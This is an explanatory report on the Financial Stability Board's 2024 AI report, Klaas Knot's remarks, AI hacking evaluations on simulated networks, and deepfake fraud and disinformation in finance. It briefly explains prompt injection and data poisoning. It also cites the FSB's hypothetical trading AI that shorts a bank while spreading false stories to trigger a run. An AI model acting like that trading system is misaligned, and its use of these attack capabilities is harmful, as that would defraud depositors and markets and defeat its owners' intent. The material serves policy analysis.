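# Klaas Knot's Financial Stability Board on AI-enabled cyberattacks, fraud and disinformation in finance

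## Klaas Knot, the Financial Stability Board and the 2024 report

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) is an international body that looks for weaknesses in the world's financial system and coordinates the authorities that regulate it. In November 2024 it published *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. Much of the report concerns generative AI, which produces new text, images, audio, video or code. The FSB warned that hostile actors could use it to strengthen cyberattacks, commit fraud and spread disinformation (false information spread to deceive). It also warned that banks and other financial firms could find their own AI models hard to check and govern.

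Klaas Knot, then president of the Dutch central bank, chaired the FSB when the report came out and presented it to the leaders of the G20, the group of large economies. In his own remarks on AI, he expressed less concern than the FSB did in the report on some points and did not address others, so it helps to distinguish his views from the FSB's.

### The FSB and its powers

The G20's leaders set up the FSB in 2009 in response to the global financial crisis. Its members are the authorities responsible for financial stability in 24 countries and jurisdictions, along with international financial institutions, international groups of regulators and supervisors, and committees of central bank experts (FSB press release for the AI report, 2024). It also consults about 70 other jurisdictions through regional groups. Its small secretariat is based in Basel.

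The FSB has no legal power over any of them. The opening page of its AI report states that its decisions are not binding and create no rights or obligations. It can publish analysis, recommend policies and monitor who adopts them, but governments and regulators decide whether to write the recommendations into their rules. In *How is the water?*, his last speech as chair, Knot (2025) said that "recommendations alone don't reduce systemic risk". Systemic risk is the risk that trouble at one firm or service spreads until the financial system stops working properly. He was talking about investment funds and other non-banks, for which the FSB had at least drafted detailed policies, something it had not yet done for AI.

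Knot led De Nederlandsche Bank, the Dutch central bank, from July 2011 and the FSB from December 2021, and left both posts on 1 July 2025. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, took over the FSB that day for a three-year term, which the FSB (2025) had confirmed at a meeting in Madrid in June. Bailey has since pressed harder on the risks of AI, and the FSB (2026) publicized his warning to the G20 about frontier AI, the most capable models available. In November 2026, Knot was one of two candidates to succeed Christine Lagarde as president of the European Central Bank, according to Nieuws.nl's *Knot open voor nieuwe ECB-crisisinstrumenten* (2026).

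### How the FSB made the report

The G20 asked for the study, which updated a 2017 FSB paper on AI and machine learning. Knot announced the study in a letter to finance ministers and central bank governors dated 20 February 2024 (FSB, 2024). The FSB drew on its member authorities' experience, existing literature and a series of meetings with outsiders.

One of those meetings was a roundtable in Paris on 22 May 2024 with the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries. The closed-door meeting followed the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. The FSB's summary, *OECD – FSB Roundtable on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Finance* (2024), therefore gives opinions without names or numbers. Participants thought AI was not yet transforming finance. They said firms were mostly exploring it and kept people in charge of whatever they automated.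 In the discussion of banking and insurance, which the organizers had framed around the industry's perspective, participants also said existing regulation covered AI well enough, a view one might expect from regulated firms.

The report combines a review of other people's findings with expert judgment. The FSB ran no experiments, built no model of an AI-driven crisis, and did not estimate the probability or cost of anything it warned about. Most of its warnings are about what "could" happen. It makes a few claims about the present, including that a handful of companies dominate the markets for AI chips and cloud computing, and that fraudsters already use generative AI.

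The caution was reasonable because nobody had decent data on how much AI financial firms were using. The FSB cited surveys by British regulators in which the share of responding firms using machine learning rose from 67% in 2019 to 72% in 2022. But around 60% of the firms approached had not replied, and large firms were over-represented among those that did. An economy-wide American survey from June 2024 put adoption below 6.7% even in finance. The surveys covered different populations and used different questions, but the wide gap between their results still shows how little the authorities could say about which firms were using AI and what kinds they were using.

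### What counts as a threat to stability

The report takes its standard from two definitions in the FSB's 2021 surveillance framework. Financial stability is the global financial system's capacity to withstand shocks without disruption to lending, payments and its other functions severe enough to harm the real economy. A vulnerability is a property of the system that reflects a build-up of imbalances, may make a shock more likely, and may cause a shock to disrupt the system.

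This standard is hard to meet and hard to test. A bank can lose a large sum to thieves without threatening financial stability. A vulnerability can also exist for years before anything triggers it, so a quiet period does not prove the FSB wrong.

Four vulnerabilities, in the FSB's judgment, stand out for their potential to increase systemic risk:

- dependence on third-party providers, the outside companies that supply financial firms with services such as cloud computing, data or AI models
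- market correlations, the tendency of firms to act alike
- cyberattacks
- model risk (the risk of loss from relying on a model that is wrong or wrongly used), along with poor data and weak governance

Most financial firms cannot afford to train a large language model, a generative AI model that learns to work with language from very large amounts of text, so they get one from a technology company, usually through a cloud service. The cloud service in turn runs on chips from very few suppliers, and some companies sell several of these products. The FSB argued that whether this reliance on third-party providers endangers the financial system depends on how critical the AI service becomes to a firm's operations and how easily the firm could replace it. In 2024 the FSB could not tell how critical AI was, even where firms already used it in lending, claims handling and portfolio management.

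The FSB judged the market for training models to be the most competitive layer of the AI supply chain and the market for chips the least. It noted that 66% of the general-purpose models released in 2023 were open source, up from 33% in 2021. Openly available models give banks alternatives to a given model provider, but they do much less to reduce dependence on chip suppliers.

Market correlations have a related cause. If many firms use the same models, or different models trained on the same data, their systems will tend to make the same predictions and trades. Firms may copy one another's choice of model, or have few good ones to choose from. They may not know that their models share data, since developers often keep their sources secret. A shock could then hit a group of firms "as if it were a single institution", and their simultaneous selling could deepen a fall in prices or set off a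 flash crash, a very fast, deep drop that often reverses within minutes. The FSB said that firms could raise the risk significantly if they let language models shape their investment strategies, but would hardly affect it if they used them to draft documents. AI might even make markets more varied if it helped investors build their own strategies.

The report covers fraud and disinformation in a separate section called "Other vulnerabilities", along with misalignment, the FSB's term for AI systems that do not work as intended or within legal and regulatory standards. Its example of misalignment is a trading system that pursues profit by betting against a bank's shares while spreading false stories to start a run on the bank. The FSB does not fully explain why it groups these three separately, and the boundary is loose, since the report's conclusion pairs fraud with cybersecurity. The FSB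 thought fraud was already happening and rising, but did not put it among the most likely sources of systemic trouble.

### From one firm's loss to systemic harm

Knot's statements and the FSB's discussion of cyberattacks cover most of the steps by which a successful attack or a convincing lie would become a crisis, though the FSB does not set out the whole path in one place.

The harm from an attack begins when customers cannot reach their money or start to doubt that the firm is sound. Much depends on the target, and the FSB was most worried about central banks, the infrastructure behind payments and trading, systemically important firms, and providers whose services nobody can quickly replace.

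Next, people withdraw their money. At a bank this can become a bank run, in which many depositors take their money out at once because they fear the bank will fail. Investment funds face the same problem when investors ask for their money back. Many funds promise investors quick repayment but hold assets that are hard to sell, so a wave of redemptions can force them to sell quickly at whatever price they can get. Knot described this in an interview published on 23 July 2026 by the Systemic Risk Centre (2026), a research center at the London School of Economics, and gave the market panic of March 2020 and the British pension-fund crisis of 2022 as examples. Borrowing makes these forced sales worse because lenders and trading partners demand more collateral as prices fall. In a Bank of England stress exercise that Knot cited, such demands accounted for more than 90% of the spikes in firms'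 need for cash.

The trouble can then spread from one firm to others. Forced sales push down the value of assets that other firms also hold. Firms that share a provider can lose service at the same time, even if they have never done business with one another, and firms with similar models may all decide to sell together.

Most incidents do not destabilise the financial system. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world, and many financial institutions had trouble carrying out their core business. The outage showed how widely one provider's mistake can cause disruption, although it was not an attack and was not caused by AI. Knot later told the G20 that financial stability had survived because engineers fixed the problem quickly. The speed of recovery can matter as much as the severity of the initial disruption. Evidence that AI has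 become good at hacking or impersonation therefore helps show whether an attack could succeed, but not whether it would destabilise the financial system.

### What Knot himself said

Knot (2024) gave the speech *The AI adventure* at an IMF and World Bank meeting in Moldova on 11 July, four months before the report appeared. He said AI was neither the great villain nor the great savior of the age. He also said it was too early to be certain of the FSB's conclusions, but that the most important risks at that point appeared to be concentration, third-party providers, herding, and model risk, including problems with explainability (how far people can tell how a model turned its inputs into its output). He did not mention cyberattacks, fraud or disinformation.

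Knot used most of the speech to argue against overreacting. He called for "a slightly more American attitude", meaning more attention to the opportunities, and warned against stifling innovation. He thought AI's risks were largely familiar ones that regulators already had tools to handle. The FSB's work was "purely analytical" at that stage, and it was not developing policy options. He did worry that the many AI applications on sale relied on perhaps three or four underlying models. This differs somewhat from the finished report, which identified chips as the tightest bottleneck.

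Knot's letter of 18 October 2024 to G20 ministers and governors (FSB, 2024) had a different tone. He wrote that cyber and operational risks "remain a significant threat to financial stability". He also reported some evidence that social media can speed up deposit runs by spreading rumors and disinformation, and said that deposits could become even less "sticky", meaning less likely to stay put, if the use of AI, digital wallets and tokenized assets grew.

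In that letter, Knot cited the CrowdStrike outage and disruptions in payment and messaging systems, but he did not say that AI would improve cyberattacks. His remark about disinformation came from a study of the March 2023 bank failures, and his remark about AI concerned how readily depositors would move their money. He did not say that AI-generated lies would cause bank runs. The February letter had been even vaguer. It promised a report on AI and, separately, noted that a cyber incident at one institution could spill over to others.

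By 15 November, the day after the report's publication, Knot had added cybersecurity to his list. In a letter to the G20's leaders, published by the FSB (2024), he summarized the AI vulnerabilities as third-party dependence and concentration, market correlations, cybersecurity, model risk and data quality, leaving out fraud and disinformation. In his last letter as chair, dated 21 April 2025 and published by the FSB (2025), he said only that the analysis was continuing and that another AI report would follow in October. In Madrid that June, he briefly linked the dangers of new technology, including AI, to the speed and scale of its adoption, giving cyberattacks as an example, and to reliance on a few key providers.

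Knot made his most direct comments on AI and hacking after he had left office. Asked in the July 2026 interview about AI as a risk to financial stability and about weaknesses in lenders' IT systems, he replied that attention had centered on the ability of frontier models to find such weaknesses. He said that many banks still run old systems that are "probably vulnerable to cyber-attacks", and that supervisors "must be extremely alert" and invest in their own knowledge of AI. He added that banks could hand tasks to AI but humans kept the responsibility, and that senior managers should have to prove they were in control.

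Knot did not warn of deepfakes (AI-generated audio, images or video that imitate real people or events) or AI-enabled fraud in any of these seven speeches, letters and interviews. The FSB issued those warnings as an institution.

### The recommendations

The FSB addressed three recommendations to itself, the bodies that set international financial standards, and national authorities. It wrote that they "may wish to" consider these steps, which is mild wording even for the FSB, and it set no deadlines.

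The first was to close the gaps in data about how financial firms use AI. Authorities could run surveys, require regulated firms to report, draw on public disclosures, and talk more to AI developers and academics. This follows from the weakness of the FSB's own evidence, and the FSB returned to it in its October 2025 follow-up report (FSB, 2025).

The FSB said authorities should also assess whether existing rules deal adequately with the vulnerabilities, at home and across borders. It thought the rules already addressed many of them, since financial firms had to manage cyber, model and third-party risks. It also suggested checking whether the rules treated banks and newer technology firms evenly.

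The third recommendation was to strengthen supervisors' capabilities by sharing information and good practice between countries and sectors, and by using AI tools in supervision. The FSB cited a survey of 64 financial regulators in which most reported lacking skills in data science and essential IT.

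## Cyberattacks: what tests of AI models and expert surveys show

The FSB's warning about cyberattacks is easier to check than most of its other warnings, because researchers can test whether an AI model can break into a simulated computer network. Such tests were few and simple when the FSB published its report in 2024. By December 2026 the best models could take over a well-secured simulated company network without human help. It is less clear how far this result applies to a real bank, and several more things would have to go wrong before a break-in at a bank caused a financial crisis.

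### Two routes to greater risk

The FSB described two ways AI could make cyberattacks worse. One is by making attackers more capable. The FSB thought generative AI could make attacks more frequent, more novel and more successful, because it lowers the skill an attacker needs, speeds up preparation, and helps attackers write malicious software and deceive employees.

Firms' own use of AI also gives attackers more targets. In data poisoning, an attacker tampers with the data a model learns from so that it later behaves wrongly. In prompt injection, an attacker slips a model instructions that make it reveal confidential information or do something else its owner did not intend. The FSB added that firms relying on specialized AI providers are also exposed to attacks on those providers.

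Tests of hacking ability are relevant only to the first route. The second depends on what firms have connected their models to, and the FSB had little data on that. A model that reads customers' emails and can move their money is a much better target for an intruder than one that only drafts memos.

### Would attackers gain first?

The FSB expected AI to help defenders too. Banks and public authorities already used it to spot unusual activity on their networks, and generative AI could help them respond to incidents faster, examine suspicious code and take over routine work. But the FSB argued that attackers might benefit more in the near term, because financial firms and regulators were checking generative AI's risks as they adopted it, while criminals were unlikely to show the same caution.

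This argument is about who adopts AI faster, so it could be right even if the technology favors defense in the long run. It also implies that the attackers' advantage should shrink as firms catch up.

The FSB cited a survey in which most respondents from the Global Cyber Resilience Group, a body of cybersecurity experts from central banks, thought generative AI would bring more benefits than risks for cybersecurity. The FSB did not report how many experts answered or how the question was worded, so the result deserves only modest weight. It is also compatible with the FSB's argument, because experts can expect AI to do more good than harm overall and still expect criminals to benefit from it first. Central bank cyber experts also told researchers they were worried about shortages of skills and IT capital, which suggests they did not expect the benefits to arrive automatically.

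Officials were still making the FSB's argument two years later. David Chismon, a chief technology officer at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued in September 2026 that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). He expected AI-enabled attacks to grow as automated defenses struggled to keep pace. Banks have particular reason to be cautious because a defensive AI agent's mistake could shut down their own payments, while an attacker whose agent makes a mistake usually loses only one attempt.

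### From single websites to whole networks

The FSB's claim that language models could already carry out attacks on their own relied on *LLM agents can autonomously hack websites*, a 2024 paper by Richard Fang and colleagues. They built test websites with 15 weaknesses and asked models to break in without telling them what the weaknesses were. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, exploited 73% of the weaknesses when given five attempts at each. The older GPT-3.5 exploited 7%, and the open models exploited none. Fang and colleagues also tried GPT-4 on about 50 real websites that they thought might be vulnerable, and it found one weakness.

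Taking over a company requires much more than breaking into a website. An intruder has to get from one machine to the next, often through dozens of steps, and a mistake at any of them can end the attack. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body within the British government, tests how well AI models do this longer task on "cyber ranges", which are simulated computer networks.

One of these ranges, called The Last Ones, represents a small company with weak defenses. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take human experts about 20 hours. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Its performance was still improving when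 it reached AISI's limit on computing effort, so a patient attacker could probably achieve more with it. Mythos failed on a second range, which simulated industrial control systems, though it got stuck in the office IT part of that network.

AISI then spent five months building a much harder test, Zero Energy, with help from the security company SpecterOps. The NCSC reviewed the design. Zero Energy has stronger security controls, and its designers did not plant an attack route for models to find. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs it completed (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

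GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI found that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour it had not seen on its ranges before. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the range to remain unsolved for much longer.

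Twelve runs is a small sample, but a model with a true success rate below about 78% would have less than a one in twenty chance of succeeding in all twelve. Comparing December with April is harder because both the networks and the models were different. The clearest evidence of progress is that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the same network that its successors beat every time.

### What this means for a defended bank

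The conditions of the December test favored the models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) notes that the institute switched off the safeguards that normally restrict the models' use for hacking, so the results do not show what the public could do with them. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, and nobody was actively defending the network.

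For a bank, the most important limitation of these tests is the lack of defenders. Large banks employ people to watch for intruders, cut off infected machines and lock compromised accounts, so an attacker who works for 15 hours may have to stay unnoticed the whole time. After the April test, AISI said it would build ranges with active monitoring and real-time response. But Zero Energy had no active defenders, so the December results don't measure how often these models would beat a competent security team.

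Zero Energy was also not a bank. Breaking into a company's network is a different task from altering account records or stopping payments, and the test did not measure how quickly a victim could recover.

The results are more worrying because an attacker can afford to try many targets at $168 a run and needs only some of them to be poorly defended. Many banks also still run the old systems that worried Knot.

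The safeguards may not protect for long either, because anyone can run an open-weight model (one whose developer has published its internal parameters) without the developer's supervision. In tests during 2025, AISI found that these models were 6 to 10 months behind the most advanced models in cyber ability, and it later measured a smaller gap. It cautioned that these results do not predict whether open models will match the jump that came with Mythos. If they do, criminals could have similar abilities in 2027, with no safeguards to get around.

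OpenAI rates both Astra models "Critical" for cyber capability, and AISI said its results support that rating. Under OpenAI's definition, a model qualifies if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. Zero Energy comes close to testing the second ability, but it cannot confirm the first because it is a simulation.

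Martin reported in the same article that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real organizations' systems during security tests over the summer of 2026, mostly by basic means. This is some evidence that the models can get into systems outside simulations, though mainly poorly secured ones.

### Attacks and defenses in 2026

For most of 2026, software makers issued security fixes at record rates, partly because AI had become good at finding flaws. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said that the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month. As late as 3 November, experts had not seen a corresponding rise in attackers exploiting such flaws, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). One might expect such a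 rise if AI were already giving attackers a large advantage. Horne nevertheless warned that an unprecedented rise in incidents was a real prospect in the months ahead.

Three weeks later the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that organizations in multiple sectors had suffered incidents, and that one widely used attack tool was reportedly behind a breach at the European Commission. The NCSC said the speed, scale, persistence and cost of attacks had changed, but stressed that none of the weaknesses were new and that the tools gave attackers no new abilities.

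These two statements can both be true. Attackers may be using AI to exploit old, neglected weaknesses more often, but not yet making much use of newly discovered ones. This would mostly threaten banks that don't keep their systems up to date.

Defenders have also benefited from AI models. In a two-week exercise, AISI staff used several frontier models to look for faults in a test version of the institute's research platform. They found and fixed several real problems, including a previously unknown one that would have let an intruder impersonate other users. This is a single example from an organization with unusual expertise in AI, and there is no success rate to compare with those from the attack tests. Still, it shows that the ability to find weaknesses can help either attackers or defenders, depending on who uses it first.

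But a fix only protects a system once it is installed. Banks have to test changes to systems that process payments all day, and many fixes arriving at once give them more to test in less time. The NCSC warned that organizations would face greater operational risk if they failed to keep up with the faster cycle. Rushing is also risky, as a faulty security update showed in 2024.

### When one supplier fails

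Microsoft estimated that the CrowdStrike outage crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, less than 1% of all those in use. It disrupted banks, airlines and hospitals on the same day because so many large organizations had bought the same product. Even a bank with excellent defenses against hackers could have lost the use of its computers, because the fault came through a supplier it trusted.

Knot credited the quick fix with protecting financial stability. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within about 80 minutes, although staff then had to repair many machines by hand. Two other things probably helped. The cause soon became public, so customers had little reason to suspect that any particular bank was failing. The update stopped computers from starting but left account records intact, so banks still knew who owned what.

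An attacker could try to remove those advantages. Britain's 2026 National Risk Register, a government list of possible emergencies, includes a worst case in which attackers overwrite the financial system's core data. *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'* (Martin, 2026) describes this scenario, in which restoring systems could take years and doubts about account balances could set off widespread withdrawals. It is a planning scenario, not a forecast, but it shows what would have to be different for an outage like CrowdStrike's to become a financial crisis.

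Losses from past attacks have been far smaller than that. The IMF's *Global Financial Stability Report* of April 2024 put the financial sector's direct losses from cyber incidents at about $12 billion over two decades, less than JPMorgan Chase earns in a typical quarter. The IMF was more concerned about rare, very large losses, whose size it estimated had more than quadrupled since 2017 to $2.5 billion, enough to leave a firm short of funds or even threaten its solvency. Direct losses exclude damage to reputation and spending on better security, so the full cost was higher. These figures predate the models that AISI tested in 2026, so they are more useful as a baseline than as a forecast.

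### How the official view moved

In 2024 neither the FSB nor Knot singled out cyberattacks as the most urgent danger from AI. Anthropic's model Mythos seems to have made regulators more concerned about them. Anthropic said that Mythos had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities in software. In May 2026 the company agreed to brief the FSB's members on the model at Bailey's request, according to National Technology News' *Global regulators seek Anthropic briefing over AI cyber threats*.

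In his letter to the G20 dated 28 August, Bailey called the potential effect of frontier AI on cyber risk the "most immediate concern". Some news reports took this to apply to the whole financial system. The FSB (2026) summary supports a narrower reading, that it is the most immediate concern about frontier AI, because the phrase follows a sentence about the dangers of frontier AI and Bailey also warned of a disorderly fall in markets. The letter was still a change of emphasis, because his previous two had concentrated on other matters, such as the Middle East conflict and private credit, as Central Banking's *Bailey warns AI could crash global financial system* points out.

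Bailey (2026) argued that frontier AI might materially change the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk, and that this could undermine confidence across markets. He told firms to prepare for several of them failing at once, or for the failure of a technology they share, and to be able to rebuild critical systems from "bare metal", meaning empty machines. This advice fits the evidence well, because if the cost of attacking keeps falling, some attacks will get through, and the harm they do will depend on how well firms can recover.

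He also asked governments to support the safe release and deployment of advanced models. This went further than the FSB's 2024 recommendations, which covered data, financial rules and supervisors' skills. A bank regulator can require a bank to improve its defenses, but it usually can't decide whether a technology company releases a model that can defeat those defenses.

*When machines attack*, a September 2026 paper from the Financial Stability Institute, part of the Bank for International Settlements, uses even stronger language. It calls frontier models a "game changer" that can find critical weaknesses and conduct complex attacks on their own, reducing the expertise, time and money that attackers need. It also describes significant opportunities for defenders, including faster discovery of vulnerabilities.

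Bailey's next letter, published on 12 October, again listed AI among the risks to the financial system, along with volatile government bond markets and private credit. The FSB delivered its finished sound practices for responsible AI adoption with the letter, and said that safe adoption would remain an important part of its work in 2027, according to *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins* (Basar, 2026). Those practices concern financial firms' own use of AI, the second of the FSB's two routes. The first route depends much more on AI developers and governments, and Bailey had warned in August that many countries still lacked safeguards for releasing advanced models.

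## Deepfake fraud and false market news: what recorded cases and losses show

Fraud and disinformation work by deceiving people, so laboratory tests like those for hacking can't measure the harm they do. Recorded cases and losses are better evidence. AI-related fraud has cost its victims a lot of money, but the losses are very small compared with what banks earn. A fake image, probably made with AI, briefly unsettled the American stock market in 2023. The evidence on bank runs is harder to interpret, because the best-studied runs began with bad news that was largely true.

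### Making fakes and spotting them

The FSB wrote in 2024 that fraud was rising, some of it carried out with AI, and that many financial firms were spending more to fight it and repair the damage. It warned that criminals could use fake identity documents, cloned voices or deepfake video to get past a bank's security checks or trick its customers. They could also defraud financial firms directly, through false insurance claims or business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as an executive or supplier and asks for a payment.

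As with cyberattacks, the FSB expected criminals to adopt AI faster than banks. For fakes, it gave the additional reason that methods for detecting AI-made content were immature and hard to put into practice, so for a while fakes would probably be easier to make than to spot.

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026), an annual summary of complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, describes AI-made content as increasingly difficult to detect and easier to make. This is a judgment, not a measured detection rate. The report also describes flaws in faked job interviews, such as lips that don't match the voice or a cough that can be heard but not seen. Better models could remove these flaws, so training staff to look for them may not help for long.

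However, a firm can stop a fraud without recognizing the fake, by calling the supposed sender back on a known number or requiring a second person to approve large payments. The best-known deepfake fraud shows how much these checks matter.

### The Arup fraud

In mid-January 2024 a finance employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a London-based engineering firm with more than 18,000 employees, received a message that appeared to come from the company's chief financial officer in Britain. The message said the company had to carry out a secret transaction, according to a police account in the South China Morning Post.

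The employee then joined a video call with what looked like the chief financial officer and several colleagues. The police said everyone else on the call was fake. Hong Kong Free Press' *Multinational loses HK$200 million to deepfake video conference scam* (2024) reports that the scammers had found video and audio of the real people on YouTube and used deepfake technology to imitate their voices.

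The employee had been suspicious at first but put the doubts aside, according to Fortune (2024). Following instructions from the call, the employee made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million ($25.6 million) to five Hong Kong bank accounts over about a week. The employee discovered the fraud only after raising the matter with headquarters. Police received a report on 29 January and had made no arrests a week later.

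Arup said the criminals had not compromised its internal systems and the loss did not affect its financial stability, according to Dezeen. The deepfakes helped the criminals overcome one person's doubts, but the fraud also depended on that person being able to send $25.6 million without confirmation from headquarters. The conversation that exposed the fraud would probably have prevented it if held a week earlier.

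The money also had to pass through banks, which can sometimes stop it. In 2025 an FBI team asked banks to freeze payments in 3,900 fraud cases and saved $679 million of the $1.16 billion that criminals had tried to steal, or 58%. Those cases include frauds of all kinds, with and without AI. Using a deepfake to make a request for money more convincing doesn't make the payment harder to trace or freeze.

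### How much fraud involves AI

The FBI's report on 2025 was its first to count AI-related losses, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). The FBI received 22,364 AI-related complaints, with losses of $893 million, about 4% of the nearly $21 billion that victims reported losing to all internet crime that year. The share varied a good deal between types of fraud, as these FBI figures show.

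| Type of fraud | All reported losses, 2025 | AI-related losses | AI-related share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $8,649 million | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $3,047 million | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Romance and other abuse of trust | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Government impersonation | $798 million | $7 million | 0.9% |
| Employment | $363 million | $13 million | 3.5% |

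Fake investments accounted for about 70% of the AI-related losses. The FBI says scammers use AI to hold thousands of conversations that look different to each victim, and to make videos in which celebrities or executives appear to endorse an investment. Scams that clone the voice of a relative in distress, which get a lot of press attention, accounted for just over $5 million. Business email compromise, the category closest to the Arup case, accounted for only $30 million, not much more than Arup alone lost.

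These numbers depend heavily on how the FBI counts. It labels a complaint "AI related" if the reported information refers to artificial intelligence. A victim who never realizes that a voice was cloned won't mention AI, so the count misses some cases. It can also include cases that involved no AI. Someone who lost money to a bogus "AI trading" scheme would probably mention AI in the complaint, even if the criminals ran the scheme entirely by hand. The FBI emphasizes the undercounting, and argues that the much larger total for investment fraud shows that many victims do not realize how far AI may be involved. The total can't show that, because criminals ran huge investment frauds long before generative AI.

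Trends over time give another rough check. Reported losses from investment fraud rose from $4.6 billion in 2023 to $8.6 billion in 2025, while losses from business email compromise barely changed, from $2.9 billion to $3.0 billion. Complaints about phishing, meaning messages that trick people into revealing passwords or other details, fell by more than a third. If generative AI had made every kind of deception much more profitable, all of these figures would probably have risen. The trends don't rule out a large effect on investment fraud, but they don't show how much of the increase AI caused. The FBI's crime types don't include insurance fraud, so its figures can't be used to test the FSB's warning about false claims.

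For financial stability, the scale of the losses matters more than the precise count. JPMorgan Chase earns more in a typical week than the year's total AI-related losses. Even if the true figure were ten times higher, it would be less than the bank earns in a quarter. Much of the loss falls on customers rather than banks, although Britain and some other countries make banks refund many victims of payment scams.

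A small bank could still suffer badly from a single large fraud, and customers might lose trust in payments if they could no longer tell whether a call from their bank was real. Recorded losses can't measure the danger to trust. The FSB said that AI-driven fraud could have "non-trivial effects on certain aspects" of the financial system, not that it would bring the system down. The evidence supports a claim of about that strength.

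### False news and share prices

The FSB made a stronger claim about disinformation, warning that generative AI could help hostile actors produce more convincing falsehoods on a large scale, and that these could cause flash crashes or bank runs. Its examples included fake pictures of customers queuing to withdraw money, and deepfakes of officials or executives speaking badly of a bank. It also noted that falsehoods unrelated to finance can move markets.

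Its main example was a fake photograph of an explosion near the Pentagon, which spread on the morning of 22 May 2023. The picture first appeared on Facebook, then reached millions of people through Twitter accounts, including those of the Russian state network RT and the financial site ZeroHedge. Just after 10 a.m. in New York, the S&P 500 index of large American companies fell about 0.3%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How a fake AI photo of a Pentagon blast went viral* (2023). It recovered as news spread that the picture was a hoax.

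Other accounts give slightly different numbers. The Express Tribune's *Fake image of Pentagon blast sparks US stock market panic* (2023) puts the fall at 0.15% and says the index was back above its starting level by 10:11, while The Star's *Fake image of a Pentagon explosion briefly goes viral* (2023) describes a ten-minute dip. None of these accounts describes anything close to a flash crash.

It isn't certain that the picture caused the fall, or that AI made the picture. The fact-checking site Snopes said only that the picture "may have" caused the fall, noting that the market fell 0.26% in the four minutes after one prominent account posted the news. The timing suggests a link, but share prices often move that much for no obvious reason. Nobody established where the image came from. Many observers suspected AI because of visible errors, such as a fence that merged into the crowd barriers.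 A newer image generator might not make those errors, so a similar fake could take longer to expose today.

*Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026), a study of realistic AI-made images, describes several later false emergencies, including pictures of airliners landing at a burning Beirut airport and a video of a bridge collapse in Chongqing. The Pentagon image is the only one it links to a fall in the market. Because the study collects examples and does not measure how often such fakes occur, it is weak evidence that they rarely move prices. Still, image generators improved greatly over those three years, and one might have expected a clearer case of a fake moving the market by now.

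A false report that did not involve AI had a much larger effect. On 7 April 2025, after President Trump's new tariffs had pushed prices down for days, a headline claimed that the White House was considering a 90-day pause. The S&P 500 jumped several percent within minutes, then gave up the gain when the White House denied the story. An account called Walter Bloomberg, unconnected to Bloomberg News, helped spread both this headline and the Pentagon picture.

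The tariff headline was one line of text that anyone could have typed. It moved prices because it concerned what investors cared about most that week, and because it was plausible. Trump announced a real pause two days later. The case suggests that a fake's timing and subject matter more than its quality. If so, AI would add to the danger mainly by letting people try many more false stories, some of which would come at a bad moment. The FSB similarly thought that disinformation would do most harm in times of stress.

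Both market moves reversed quickly because officials could deny the stories and investors could buy or sell again at once. Bank runs are harder to reverse. A bank that loses enough deposits may have to sell assets at a loss, so a false rumor that it is failing can become true before anyone corrects it.

### Social media and the runs of March 2023

The FSB's *Depositor Behaviour and Interest Rate and Liquidity Risks in the Financial System* (2024), the study behind Knot's remark about rumors and deposit runs, compared the bank failures of March 2023 with earlier runs in a survey of more than 70 banks. The three fastest runs that month drained 20% to 30% of deposits in a day, two to three times the highest one-day outflow in the earlier cases. Customers of Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender to technology companies, withdrew $42 billion in 24 hours.

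Social media may have contributed to this speed. The study cites research by Cookson and colleagues, who found a large spike in Twitter messages about Silicon Valley Bank on 9 March, the day the run began. They also found that other banks' shares fell further if Twitter users had discussed those banks more beforehand, especially if the banks had similar weaknesses. But the FSB found no conclusive evidence that the same was true of deposits, which matter more in a run. The spike on 9 March could also mean that people were talking about a run already under way.

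There are other explanations for the speed. These banks relied unusually heavily on deposits above the government insurance limit, and the owners of those deposits had good reason to leave first. Many Silicon Valley Bank depositors belonged to the same close community of start-ups and investors. Research using payment records found that large institutions drove the American runs, and their treasurers can watch a bank's share price without using Twitter. Shares in the affected banks had generally begun to fall before the runs.

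An Italian study that the FSB also cites gives better evidence of an effect on ordinary customers, because it looks at deposits and not just share prices. Accornero and Moscatelli (2018) found that retail deposits grew more slowly at banks with more negative sentiment on Twitter, particularly if the banks were already in trouble. This is a correlation, and slower growth is much less serious than a run.

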